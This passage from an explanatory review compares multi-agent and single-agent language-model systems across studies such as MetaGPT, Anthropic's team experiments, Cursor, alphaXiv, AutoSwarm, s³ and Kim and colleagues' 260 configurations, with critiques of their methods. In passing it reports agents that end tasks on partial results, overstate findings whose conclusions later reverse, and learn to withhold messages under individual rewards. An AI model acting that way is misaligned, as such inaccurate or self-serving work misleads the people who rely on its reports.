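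Under minimal instructions, orchestrators that kept working while their workers ran scored about 6 points lower than those that waited for the workers' results. The orchestrators that didn't wait often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. Telling orchestrators to collect every report before proceeding closed the gap.

A test with newer models gives less reason to expect a gain from teams. Vals AI's *Do Agent Teams Pay Off?* (2026) compared single agents with orchestrated teams on Vibe Code Bench, another coding test, using GPT 6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 at two levels of reasoning effort. Teams cost 1.8 to 5.1 times as much as single agents, and the difference in score was statistically significant only for GPT 6 Sol at medium effort.

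### Standard documents in a message pool

In *MetaGPT*, the simulated software company from 2023, agents write documents in fixed formats and put them in a common message pool, and none has the job of collecting reports. A product manager writes a list of requirements. An architect turns this into a design that names the files and specifies how the parts of the program connect. A project manager splits the design into tasks, an engineer writes the code, and a tester checks it.

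Each agent subscribes to the kinds of document its role needs and starts work once they are all in a shared pool. An engineer agent, for example, can get the design without asking the architect or reading through a conversation. Several agents can also use the same document.

The fixed format makes some omissions easy to notice, such as a design with no list of files. But agents leave out anything that has no place in the template. Suppose the product manager considers letting players save a game and rejects the idea because the user wants no files left on the computer. If the requirements don't mention saving, the engineer may add it as an obvious improvement. A mistake in a document can also spread, because every later agent treats the document as settled.

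Some newer systems pass documents between agents to limit what each one sees. In *Collaborative AI agents for autonomous experimental research with solid-state quantum spins* (2026), a manager passes proposals, manuscripts and reports between agents that plan physics experiments. Agents that propose ideas don't see one another's proposals, which should keep the ideas more varied. A reviewer that judges whether an experiment is feasible gets the manuscript and a full description of the equipment, but not the earlier discussion.

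The reviewers of the final manuscript start with an empty history and see neither the code nor the raw data, so they will miss an error in the code unless it leaves some trace in the text.

### A shared forum for finding software flaws

Agents that share a forum can choose their own work and post their findings there. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested this with 45 agents that looked for security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. All the agents received the same prompt, and each had its own virtual machine, a simulated computer that it could use freely. The agents reviewed each other's findings, and a separate agent then decided whether each submission was valid and new.

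This team found 266 flaws using Claude Mythos Preview and 27 million tokens. Independent agents with the same model found 21 using 6.5 million tokens. The team found about ten flaws per million tokens, and the independent agents found about three.

Much of this difference comes from where the agents looked. Anthropic had assigned the independent agents to parts of each project's core directories, while the team could search anywhere. Roughly half of the team's findings were outside the core directories. Inside those directories, Anthropic considers the two methods comparable in tokens per flaw. Counting only the team's findings there, but all of its tokens, still gives about five flaws per million tokens, against three for the independent agents, but one run of each method is too little to establish a difference of that size.

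Only 12 flaws appeared in both sets of results, and Anthropic describes the methods as largely complementary. The different search areas again explain part of the small overlap. The team still found more than half of the independent agents' 21 flaws without being told where to look.

The experiment changed two things at once by giving the team both a forum and the freedom to choose where to search. Giving 45 agents the same freedom and number of tokens, but no forum, would show how much the forum contributed. The agents on the forum built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw, which might help in a longer search.

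### Shared code repositories

Agents that write one program together depend on each other's work, unlike agents that search for flaws. They usually share a code repository, which holds the common version of the program. Each agent changes its own copy and then asks to merge the changes. The others can see the merged code, but not what an agent is about to write or why it chose a design. Two agents may therefore change the same lines in different ways, as often happened with the older models in Anthropic's game-building experiment.

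Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, found two more problems in its own teams of coding agents. In these teams, planner agents split up the work and worker agents write the code. Sometimes two planners that didn't know about each other built the same feature in different ways. Planners that did know about each other sometimes kept reversing each other's changes. Software can detect conflicting edits, but it can't determine which design is better.

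Cursor now has planners make the design decisions themselves and tells them never to leave the same question open in two branches of the work. Agents also record their decisions in shared design documents. According to The Decoder's *Cursor's agent swarm suggests cheaper models can handle most coding*, the code links to these documents, so an agent that finds an odd piece of code can look up the reason for it.

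Cursor asked its old and new systems to rebuild the database program SQLite from its 835-page manual. Every version of the new system passed all the tests, which the agents had never seen, while the old one got stuck in conflicting changes. But Cursor was reporting on its own product, and the new system had other improvements besides the design documents, including a neutral agent that resolved conflicts, so the result doesn't show how much the documents helped.

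Cursor also gave different reviewers different information. One saw everything the worker had done, another saw only the result, and a third saw only the code repository. None of them caught every problem, but together they were more reliable.

Agents can sometimes divide work without exchanging anything. In another coding project, Anthropic let each agent run a random 1% or 10% of the tests. The sample differed between virtual machines, so together the agents covered all the files. Each agent's sample stayed the same, so it could compare the results before and after a change.

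### The alphaXiv experiment

Agents can also share finished research. *AgentRxiv* (Schmidgall and Moor, 2025) introduced a server where groups of research agents upload their reports and retrieve other groups' reports. A much larger experiment ran for 12 weeks from August to November 2026 on alphaXiv, a website for discussing research papers before journals publish them.

According to Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, 936 agents published 936 studies on topics such as the training and inner workings of language models. Humans chose the broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designs and analyses. An agent typically carried out one study from beginning to end, whereas Cohere's workers each did part of one task. While working on their studies, the agents traded criticism, scripts and protocols, and they exchanged about 9,500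 messages in 229 chat rooms they had created.

The Russian article *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* reports that two AI judges compared 202 of the agents' papers with similar human papers, without knowing which were which. The judges gave the agents' papers higher marks for experimental rigour (9.02 out of 10, against 7.00) and for matching claims to evidence (9.32 against 7.23). The human papers scored slightly higher on novelty (7.45 against 7.05) and significance (7.34 against 7.04). The study also found that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

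These marks for rigour should be read with caution, because the judges rated the text of the papers. Language models write careful-sounding prose well, and an AI judge may reward it. Similarly, when the agents' own reviewers relied on the manuscript alone, the agents often overlooked errors in the code and overstated findings of no effect.

The Vietnamese news site Báo Mới, in *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học*, reports that rerunning the code and checking the data reversed the main conclusion in 77 of 156 cases. These cases had already attracted serious criticism, so the figure isn't an error rate for all 936 studies. The reversals show how much can depend on whether a reviewer sees the code and data as well as the text. In the last week, one laboratory started a journal whose AI reviewers ran the code and caught flaws that reviewers of the text had missed.

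The experiment provides less evidence about whether sharing improved the research. Testing that would require a comparison with similar agents working alone, because a comparison with human papers can't isolate the effect of sharing. The agents did publicly correct some of their own claims before publication, which could have kept others from building on mistakes. The agents' independence is also uncertain, because the laboratories themselves reported how much humans had intervened.

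## Does the structure have to be designed, or can models organise themselves?

In the alphaXiv experiment, agents chose their own studies and created their own chat rooms. In MetaGPT, people decided in advance which agent writes each document and which agents read it. Researchers disagree about which approach will work better as models improve.

A written procedure can contain knowledge about the work, such as the need to test code before handing it over. It can also keep two agents from doing the same job, and it gives weaker models something to follow. But its designer has to guess what a task needs before anyone has started it. Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026), in *s³*, point out that reasoning models improved most by training on problems with checkable answers, not by following strategies that people wrote. They expect the same to hold for teamwork.

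Even a team left to organise itself works with a forum, tools and a prompt that people supplied, so in practice designers choose which decisions to leave to the agents.

### Free roles in a fixed order

Dochkina (2026), in *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles*, compared eight coordination protocols, which are rules for who acts when and what each agent sees. She used eight models and teams of 4 to 256 agents. She reports more than 25,000 runs in total, but her table of experiments adds up to 20,810. She gives results for four protocols and leaves the other four, which imitate biological processes, for a later paper.

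The table shows the scores from a pilot with eight agents, all using GPT-4.1-mini, on the two harder of four levels of task.

| Protocol | How agents get their roles | What an agent sees before it works | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | One agent assigns them | Its assignment | 0.640 |
| Sequential | Each agent chooses when its turn comes | The finished work of every agent before it | 0.724 |
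| Broadcast | All agents announce an intention, then decide | The others' intentions | 0.510 |
| Shared | All agents choose at the same time | The roles that agents took in earlier tasks | 0.503 |

In the Sequential protocol, the scaffold fixes the order in which the agents act, and the agents decide everything else. If the task is to plan a company's move to a stricter security system, the first agent might list the existing systems. The second reads this list and decides to write the access rules, and the third might estimate the cost. An agent that finds nothing useful to add can abstain.

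Sequential scored 44% higher than Shared and 13% higher than Coordinator. Dochkina then compared Sequential with Coordinator using 16 agents and stronger models on tasks with several dependent phases. Sequential scored higher with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.875 against 0.767), DeepSeek v3.2 (0.829 against 0.738) and GLM-5 (0.800 against 0.713).

She attributes the low Shared score to agents duplicating roles because they choose at the same moment and can't see one another's choices. Something similar happened in an early version of Anthropic's game-building experiment, where thirty agents running on the same model started at the same time and 18 of them created a code branch named "mvp-game-loop". Copies of one model in the same situation tend to make the same choice. A fixed order avoids this duplication because the second agent can see what the first has done.

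But a Sequential agent both chooses its own role and reads the others' finished work, while a Coordinator's workers run in parallel and see only their assignments. The advantage might therefore come entirely from reading earlier work. One could test this by having agents work in sequence with roles assigned by a coordinator. The published results don't include that comparison, so they don't fully support the advice in the paper's title.

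The Coordinator is also a fairly weak form of central control. It plans once, whereas the orchestrator in Anthropic's research system reads its workers' reports and can then create more workers. The Sequential protocol has drawbacks too, because its sixteen agents have to work one after another and the later ones have a lot to read. DeepSeek used about 47,000 tokens per task under this protocol, compared with about 28,000 under a Coordinator, a figure inferred from its reported score per token.

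#### Do only strong models benefit from freedom?

Dochkina concludes that self-organisation helps strong models and harms weak ones. In a test with eight agents, Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.594 when agents chose their roles and 0.574 when the roles were fixed. GLM-5 scored 0.519 with chosen roles and 0.574 with fixed ones.

This is weak evidence for a general threshold, because it comes from two models and Sonnet gained only 0.02. GLM-5 also counts as one of the strong models in the earlier comparison, where it did 12% better in the Sequential protocol than under a Coordinator. GPT-4.1-mini, a small and older model, gained about as much in the pilot. Weaker models may be able to choose their own roles when they can read the work done so far, and have trouble only when they can't.

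#### How the quality was judged

A separate language model marked each solution from 1 to 4 for accuracy, completeness, coherence and readiness for use. The score is the sum of the marks divided by 16:

Q = (accuracy + completeness + coherence + actionability) / 16

Q therefore runs from 0.25 to 1. Sonnet's scores of 0.875 and 0.767 correspond to 14 and about 12.3 marks out of 16, so the 14% advantage is less than two marks.

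The tasks were synthetic, and the hardest had no single correct answer to check against. Dochkina acknowledges that a model judge may prefer longer answers and that she has yet to compare its marks with human ratings. This could affect the main result, because agents that build on one another's text could produce a more coherent document without making a better plan. In Muralidharan and colleagues' experiments on discussion, a model judge gave higher marks to the flat teams that were less accurate.

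Some of the scores are also hard to explain. When 32 agents worked in fixed structures, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.971 and the much stronger Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.689. Dochkina takes this as a sign that strong models need freedom, but DeepSeek scored 0.978 in the same structures. Providers' usage limits also cut the number of tasks some models completed, which may have distorted the comparison.

Her finding that teams can grow from 64 to 256 agents without losing quality comes from the easiest tasks, where teams of 64 already scored 0.964 and had almost no room to improve. About 45% of the agents in the largest teams did nothing. All the comparisons are between teams, so they don't show whether self-organised agents do better than a single agent.

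### Anthropic's game-building experiment

In August 2026, Anthropic reported on teams that had to build a text-based fantasy game playable in a web browser. Teams of 10 to 80 agents worked for 12 hours. Each agent had its own virtual machine, and all of them shared a forum and a code repository. Anthropic tried three prompts:

- The baseline prompt told the agents to form teams and work together.
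- A second prompt said which teams to form, such as core programming, artistic direction and play testing.
- A third made one agent the chief executive and told the others to take assignments from it.

According to Anthropic, the prompts made little difference. All the games were bad, with confusing interfaces, rules that were very hard to learn, and a speed that didn't suit people. But when every game fails, the benefits of a better structure are hard to detect. The hierarchy in the third prompt was also only an instruction. A scaffold that let agents start work only on the chief executive's orders would be a stronger test of design.

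The model made a much larger difference to how the agents worked together. Anthropic measured this in two ways. The first was the share of pull requests (requests to merge changes) that the team had merged by the end of the run.

The second measure, code sharing, shows how far agents work on the same files. If an agent wrote a proportion p of a file, others wrote 1 − p of it. Anthropic averages 1 − p over all the files, giving more weight to files where the agent wrote a larger proportion:

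code sharing = Σ p(1 − p) / Σ p

An agent that was the sole author of all its files scores 0. One that wrote 90% of one file and 10% of another scores (0.09 + 0.09) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.18. One that wrote 10% of each of five files scores 0.9. Anthropic reports the median agent's score.

| Models | Pull requests | Code sharing |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Few merged, especially in large teams | Agents changed the same files, often in conflicting ways |
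| Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview | Most merged | Agents mostly kept to their own files |
| Sonnet 5 | Most merged | Higher than for other models with a high merge rate |

In teams of 80, Sonnet 4.6 agents opened 876 pull requests and Opus 4.6 agents opened 980, but they merged few of them. Agents often abandoned their changes after a conflict. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided this by "hardly working together at all", in Anthropic's words.

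That description may be too harsh. Human programmers also divide a large program into parts with different owners so that they can work independently. Low code sharing could mean that the agents ignored each other, or that they divided the work well. A good game would have helped to settle this, but no team produced one. The experiment shows that newer models handle a shared repository better under the same instructions, but not that they can organise a large project.

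### A team planned by a model

A scaffold can also let a model choose the roles while the scaffold's code enforces the procedure, as in *AutoSwarm* (Li, Li and Huang, 2026). Before the work starts, a planning model reads the task and proposes a team, and it must justify each role by stating what the team would lose without it. Agents then divide the work into units, each with an expected output, acceptance conditions and a supervisor to review it.

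The scaffold lets an agent start a unit only after a reviewer has accepted all the results that unit depends on. If one agent extracts figures from a company's accounts and another uses them in a valuation, the valuation can't start until a reviewer has accepted the figures. The roles stay fixed during the run, but agents can add or revise units.

The researchers tested AutoSwarm on Plancraft, a set of 117 problems about crafting items in a simulation of the game Minecraft. They used GPT-5.6 Luna for every system and ran nearly all comparisons only once. They also built versions of the four team arrangements from Kim and colleagues' study.

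| System | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| AutoSwarm | 74.4% |
| AutoSwarm without specified outputs and acceptance conditions | 70.1% |
| Independent agents | 70.1% |
| AutoSwarm without review by supervisors | 61.5% |
| Single agent (Codex, OpenAI's coding agent) | 60.7% |
| Codex with its built-in subagents | 59.0% |
| Hybrid | 52.1% |
| Centralised | 48.7% |
| Decentralised | 39.3% |

The three arrangements in which agents exchanged messages did worse than the single agent, so a badly chosen structure can hurt performance. Review seems to be the most valuable part of AutoSwarm, since removing it eliminated nearly all of the gain over a single agent. People designed the review procedure, which is a point in favour of designing the structure.

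AutoSwarm's lead over independent agents is only five problems out of 117, and another run could easily change it. The main results also omit token use, so extra computation may explain some of the gain over a single agent.

On LongCLI-Bench, a set of 20 long programming tasks, AutoSwarm raised the pass rate by 10 to 15 percentage points with three different models. Each system attempted every task twice, so the gain was four to six more successes in 40 attempts. On 80 investment banking tasks, AutoSwarm met every requirement 41.3% of the time, compared with 35.3% for the same model in the benchmark's official results. The official results used a different scaffold, so the planned team may not be the only cause of the difference.

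### Training a team with one reward

The systems described so far rely on what a model already knows about teamwork. Developers can also train models to work in teams through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that earned high rewards. This is harder with a team than with a single model because it is hard to tell from the team's result what each member contributed. A member may have done nothing towards a success, or excellent work in a team that failed. Researchers call this the credit assignment problem.

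Jha and colleagues handle it in s³ by comparing whole teams. A team consists of copies of one small model with no leader or roles. Each agent works on its own copy of the task and can send messages or read them whenever it chooses. All members get the same reward:

R = S × (1 − 0.25 × share of the token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent finds the correct answer and 0 otherwise. A team that succeeds using half its allowance scores 0.875. Even a wasteful success scores at least 0.75, so it always scores higher than a failure.

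For each problem, eight teams make separate attempts. The training method then calculates each team's advantage, which says how much better it did than the others:

advantage = (team's reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If two teams succeed with half their allowance and six fail, the average reward is 0.219 and the standard deviation is 0.379. The successful teams have an advantage of 1.73, and the others have −0.58. Every token that a member of a successful team wrote becomes more likely, including those of an idle or mistaken member. But such behaviour also appears in failed teams, where it becomes less likely, so the two effects tend to cancel out over many problems. Behaviour that is more common in successful teams, such as sending a useful message, becomes more likely overall.

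*Multi-Agent Deep Research* (2025) adapts Group Relative Policy Optimisation (GRPO), which normally compares single answers, to a main agent and its sub-agents. The adapted method, M-GRPO, calculates separate advantages for the main agent and the sub-agents instead of giving all the agents the same one. The main agent may call a sub-agent once in one attempt and five times in another, so M-GRPO also has to arrange these uneven numbers of calls into regular batches for training.

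A simpler solution is to train only the orchestrator. *Process-Supervised Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Reliable Clinical Reasoning* (2026) trains a supervisor in its main experiments and leaves the sub-agents unchanged. The supervisor earns rewards for intermediate steps as well as for the final result, which gives it more precise feedback. But the sub-agents can't learn to write better reports.

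#### Agents that work at different speeds

A message about a dead end is useful only if it arrives before a teammate has gone the same way. If every agent had to wait for the slowest one, the team would waste time. If a few agents occupied the server, they might finish most of their search before their waiting teammates could help.

s³ lets each agent generate at most 1,024 tokens before the server can turn to another. When a message arrives, the scaffold adds a notification to the recipient's history at the next break, and the recipient decides whether to read it. An agent that has finished uses no tokens until a new message wakes it.

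#### Comparison with agents trained alone

Jha and colleagues trained teams of four agents on two tasks. In the first, each agent received a private number, and the team had to produce a sorted list of all the numbers. No agent can do this alone, so the task tests communication, not whether a team is better than a single agent.

Teams trained with the shared reward succeeded 93% of the time, compared with 35% for teams that learned by imitating successful attempts. When each agent earned a reward only for its own correct list, success fell to 13%. Sending a number helped only the other agents, so many learned to wait for messages and never send any. In about 80% of teams trained with the shared reward, every agent ended up announcing its number exactly once. The prompt had shown an example of such a message, but nobody had trained the agents to follow this pattern.

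In the second task, each agent searches for an exit in a tree of rooms with three doors at every junction, and the team succeeds as soon as one agent finds it. The researchers compared their teams with best-of-N, using agents that had been trained alone and giving them the same number of attempts and the same token allowance per agent.

With four agents, the team's advantage wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. With six, the team succeeded about seven percentage points more often. Messages seem to be the reason, because teams trained without them scored 19 points lower with four agents, and their agents visited the same rooms much more often. All agents saw the doors in the same order and tended to try the first one. Teams without messages did much worse when the exit was behind the third door, while teams with messages did about equally well wherever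 it was.

Before reinforcement learning, the agents had trained on demonstrations of the search that included messages, so they didn't discover this way of working entirely on their own. Without the demonstrations, four-agent teams had no significant advantage over solo agents. The models were also very small (0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters), and the researchers trained each version only once.

Larger systems may use teams for speed rather than to solve problems that solo agents can't. Jha and colleagues cite Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, whose agent swarm splits a task among parallel subagents to get an answer sooner.

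### OpenAI's account of its own training

OpenAI's Noam Brown has discussed the background to the company's training of agents with messaging tools in interviews. In June 2025, according to Understanding AI, he thought much of the field relied on methods that needed too much handholding and wouldn't scale. He later called multi-agent behaviour "a very difficult thing to train". He attributed OpenAI's progress mainly to more general and powerful models and didn't explain what else had changed.

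Brown told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Noam Brown*, that a team avoids a very long wait for the answer but uses computation less efficiently than a single agent, because no member has the whole context. He also gave the model most of the credit for OpenAI's 10,000-agent mathematics run.

This is a developer's account and isn't backed by a published comparison between models trained together and models trained alone. It still affects how to interpret apparent self-organisation. When OpenAI's agents formed teams without instructions during an evaluation in July 2026, they were probably drawing on habits their training had encouraged.

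## Does a team beat a single agent given the same budget?

A team usually uses more computation than a single agent, so a higher score may come from the extra computation and not from cooperation. Cohere's coding teams, for example, outscored single agents but cost three to seven times as much. To show that cooperation helped, researchers have to compare the team with another way of using the same budget.

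Suppose one agent solves 50% of the problems in a test using 100,000 tokens per problem, and a team of four such agents solves 60% using 400,000. Fair comparisons for the team would be a single agent with 400,000 tokens per problem, or best-of-N with four agents that use 100,000 each. If the four agents in best-of-N succeed or fail independently, about 94% of the problems (1 − 0.5⁴) will be solved by at least one agent. Copies of one model tend to fail on the same problems, so the real figure would be lower, but it could still exceed 60%.

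Whether a team does better can depend on what it is compared with. In *Local Work, Global Progress* (2026), a team met both of its targets in 19 of 20 runs, while a single agent met them in 9. The best of six independent agents met them in 16, which isn't significantly different from the team's result, although the team's median error was lower.

Studies also differ in what they hold equal, which may be tokens, model calls, moves in a game or the information agents can access.

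### A comparison of 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues first released their study in December 2025. They tested their five arrangements (single, independent, centralised, decentralised and hybrid) with nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the arrangements had the same tools and task prompts. They ran all nine models on four benchmarks but only eight on the other two, because Anthropic had withdrawn Claude Sonnet 3.7. This gives (4 × 9 + 2 × 8) × 5 = 260 configurations.

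The table shows the single agents' average score on each benchmark and the relative change for the best and worst team arrangements reported.

| Benchmark | Task | Single agent | Best team arrangement | Worst team arrangement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | Centralised, +80.8% | Independent, +57% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | Decentralised, +9.2% | Independent, −35% |
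| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | Decentralised, +5.6% | Independent, −11% |
| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | Independent, +1.7% | Centralised, −19.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | Hybrid, −2.1% | Independent, −14.9% |
| Plancraft | Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | Hybrid, −39.1% | Independent, −70.0% |

These are relative changes, so the 80.8% gain is a rise from 34.9% to 63.1%, and the 70.0% loss is a fall from 56.8% to 17.0%. Across all the benchmarks and team arrangements, the average change was −0.3%.

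Records of the runs suggest why the two extremes differ so much. On Finance Agent, a single agent searched the news and then company filings, but covered neither in depth. A centralised team assigned news and regulation to one worker, company filings to another and business operations to a third, and all three could search at once. On Plancraft, a single agent can make a wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the stone and crafting. In a centralised team, only one of the three workers did anything necessary. The other two were assigned the recipe look-up, which is instant, and the inventory, which every agent can already see.

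The 70% loss is poor evidence against independent attempts in general, because this arrangement doesn't select the best attempt. In the later AutoSwarm tests on Plancraft, independent agents did better than a single agent, while the other three team arrangements still did worse. Coordination therefore seems to hurt performance on this task more reliably than working independently does.

The budgets also may not have been equal. Kim and colleagues say they matched total reasoning tokens, at about 4,800 per trial, as well as the maximum number of iterations. But single agents achieved about three times as many successes per 1,000 tokens as centralised teams, although their overall success rates were almost the same (46.6% and 46.3%). If both had used the same number of tokens, their successes per 1,000 tokens would also have been nearly the same. Perhaps only reasoning tokens were matched,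 and the teams used more tokens to write and read messages. If so, the teams did worse on Plancraft despite using more computation, and the extra computation could explain part of their gain on Finance Agent.

### Tools, strong single agents and spreading errors

Kim and colleagues report three patterns in these results.

First, coordination uses more of the budget on tasks with many tools. A centralised team took 27.7 turns on average, compared with 7.2 for a single agent. With a fixed budget, each team member has less left for learning and using a large set of tools.

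The evidence for this pattern is weak. Centralised teams lost only 1.2% on Workbench, which has the most tools (16), but 19.2% on Terminal-Bench, which has two. In the researchers' statistical model, the relevant term multiplies an arrangement's efficiency (its success rate divided by its relative number of turns) by the number of tools, and its coefficient is −0.096. Taken alone, this term lowers the predicted score of efficient arrangements as the number of tools grows. The single agent is the most efficient arrangement, so this is the opposite of what the researchers' explanation predicts.

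The second pattern is that a team tends to lose once a single agent scores more than about 45%. A strong single agent leaves less room for improvement, while coordination still costs something. In the statistical model, the effect of adding agents is proportional to

0.040 − 0.236 × P

where P is the single agent's score on a standardised scale. The effect is zero when P = 0.170, which corresponds to a raw score of about 45%. However, the 0.040 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the position of the threshold is imprecise.

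The threshold correctly predicted whether teams would help in 15 of 16 combinations (94%) of model and benchmark on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench. But the researchers also used the results from these two benchmarks in the final statistical model, so this is an independent check only if they had fixed the threshold beforehand. Decentralised teams on Workbench are an exception, because they gained 5.6% on average over single agents that already scored 62.9%.

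Chance could also create some of this pattern, because the same runs supply both the single agent's baseline and the score the team has to beat. If the single agent gets lucky, its baseline is high and the team appears to lose, even if the two are equally good. On SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, each configuration attempted only 20 tasks, and its score had a margin of error of about 20 percentage points.

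The third pattern is that the amount by which agents amplify errors varies with how they are organised. Kim and colleagues estimate that independent agents amplify errors by a factor of 17.2, compared with 7.8 for decentralised teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralised teams, whose orchestrator can check the workers' results before combining them.

These figures estimate the extra work caused by coordination failures, based on an analysis of tokens in the records of the runs. They can't be ratios of wrong answers, because single agents already failed on 53.4% of tasks. Independent agents failed on 63.0%, which is 1.18 times the single-agent rate, and for centralised teams the ratio was about 1.01. Central checking may well stop some errors, but the difference in final results is far smaller than the difference between 17.2 and 4.4.

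### What the statistical model can predict

Kim and colleagues tested their statistical model by cross-validation. They fitted it to four fifths of the configurations, predicted the scores of the remaining fifth, and repeated this until every configuration had been in the test group. R² compares the model's errors with those from always guessing the average score. A value of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means the model did no better than guessing the average.

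Their statistical model accounts for about 37% of the variation in scores (R² = 0.373). A simpler version that uses only the language model's general capability, the number of tools and the number of agents reaches an R² of 0.360. Adding the single agent's baseline and all the measures of how agents coordinate raises this by only 0.013.

The model also can't show which aspect of coordination matters. Each arrangement has one value for each coordination measure, such as overhead or error amplification, and the researchers use the same values on every benchmark. This gives them only five different sets of values, too few to separate the effects of so many measures.

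The predictive model identified the best of the five arrangements in 87% of held-out configurations, compared with 54% for a model based only on capability and 20% for a random choice. This suggests that someone who has tested several models on a kind of task can predict which arrangement will suit another model. It doesn't show that the choice carries over to new kinds of task, and scores were hard to predict when the researchers held out whole benchmarks. The rule also needs the single agent's score, so a user has to run the single agent first.

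A further statistical check accounted for the dependence between configurations from the same benchmark, and Kim and colleagues say it confirms the threshold. However, the term that passed most clearly shows only that every arrangement tends to do better where a single agent does better. The threshold comes from the term that combines the single agent's score with the number of agents, which they class as a "directional pattern".

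Kim and colleagues are more cautious in the journal version. They repeat the 260 configurations, the R² of 0.373 and the 87% in its abstract, but they call the threshold "a practical selection rule rather than a universal scaling principle". The abstract omits the preprint's extreme gains and losses, its 45% figure and its two error amplification factors.

### The argument from information lost in handoffs

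A more general argument against teams is that information can be lost when one agent passes its results to another. Suppose a team must find where the composer of a certain film was born. One agent finds that the composer is John Smith, a pianist who died in 1980, but passes on only the name. The next agent then looks up a different John Smith. A single agent doing the whole task would still have the other details in its context.

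Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, state this argument formally. Let Y be the correct answer, C the full context available to a single agent, and M the messages that a team produces from C. The mutual information I(Y; C) measures how much knowing C reduces uncertainty about Y. A result called the data processing inequality then gives

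I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

Processing C into messages therefore can't add information about the answer, so the best possible use of C makes no more errors than the best possible use of M. Anyone who has C could write the same messages and answer from them exactly as the team does.

The inequality has two limits. It concerns the best possible use of the information, but a real model may overlook a fact in a long context. It also ignores the work needed to reach an answer. For example, the number 8,051 determines its prime factors, but a message that gives them as 83 and 97 still helps an agent with little time.

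The argument also assumes that the messages are derived only from information the single agent already has. If two workers run different searches or experiments, their messages can contain facts missing from the single agent's context. *PACE* (2026) similarly lists divided contexts, parallel use of external tools and separate environments for running code as ways for a team to escape the limit.

### Equal limits on thinking

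Tran and Kiela tested the argument on questions that require linking several facts, taken from two datasets, FRAMES and MuSiQue. The agents had no tools. The single agent and each team got the same budget of thinking tokens, which are the tokens a model uses for intermediate reasoning, excluding the prompt and the final answer. Each team divided its budget among its members.

In the sequential team, a planner split the question into steps, one worker handled each step and passed on its result, and a final agent wrote the answer. This team was the closest match to a single agent, since both reason one step at a time. In other teams, workers had different roles, two agents criticised each other's answers, or a judge chose among independent answers (the ensemble). The ensemble's judge was also a language model, so this design isn't the same as best-of-N with a reliable verifier.

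The table shows average accuracy across the two datasets and four models: Qwen3-30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Limit on thinking tokens | Single | Sequential | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 36.3% | 37.0% | 28.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.1% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.3% | 42.0% | 42.0% |

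With a budget of 1,000 tokens, the single agent scored higher than every team. With 10,000, three of the teams scored almost as high as the single agent, but they also used more of their budget than it did. Tran and Kiela set equal upper limits and didn't require the agents to use all their tokens. On FRAMES with Qwen, the single agent used about 1,300 thinking tokens on average, while the debate used about 4,100 and the ensemble about 5,600.

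The teams' lead at 100 tokens is hard to interpret, because such a small limit leaves little room for reasoning and Gemini doesn't follow it strictly. With Gemini 2.5 Pro on MuSiQue, the reported number of thinking tokens under this limit was 320 for a sequential team and 84 for the single agent. At larger limits, Gemini's teams also wrote more visible reasoning than the single agent. Prompting a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent to consider several interpretations before answering improved its MuSiQue score from 33.1% to 35.4% at the 1,000-token limit.

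In an exception to the general result, debate with Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.0% on MuSiQue at the 5,000-token limit, compared with 41.9% for the ordinary single agent and 45.5% for a single agent asked to consider several interpretations.

The researchers also looked for direct signs of lost information. On MuSiQue, with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 1,000 tokens, the single agent was right and the sequential team wrong on 124 questions. In 23 of these, the team had written the correct answer in its reasoning but didn't give it at the end. In the rest, the correct answer never appeared in the team's reasoning. The team was right and the single agent wrong on 72 questions, and the single agent had lost a correct answer in 9 of them. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent, and it often drifted from the question.

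#### When the context is corrupted

The theory predicts that a team may catch up when a single agent can't make good use of its context. To test this, Tran and Kiela let Qwen reason, damaged the text of its reasoning, and then had it answer from the damaged version. They deleted words, masked them, replaced them with random ones or added irrelevant sentences.

The single agent did better than the sequential team when 30% of the words were masked or replaced with random words. The team did better when 70% were replaced, but the single agent kept a small lead when 70% were only masked. The single agent also stayed ahead when the researchers added irrelevant sentences. Random words can mislead an agent as well as remove information, and dividing the work into steps may give the team more chances to recover.

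The experiment supports the idea that a damaged context removes the single agent's advantage. But replacing most of an agent's notes with random words is very different from giving it a long but accurate history, so the experiment doesn't show how long an ordinary task must be before the advantage disappears.

A test that counted calls to the model had a similar result to the main experiment. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), the success rates of a team and a single agent differed by 1.5 percentage points, well within the noise. When the researchers gave the team two to three times as much computation, both succeeded 73.9% of the time.

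### Teams that share verified progress

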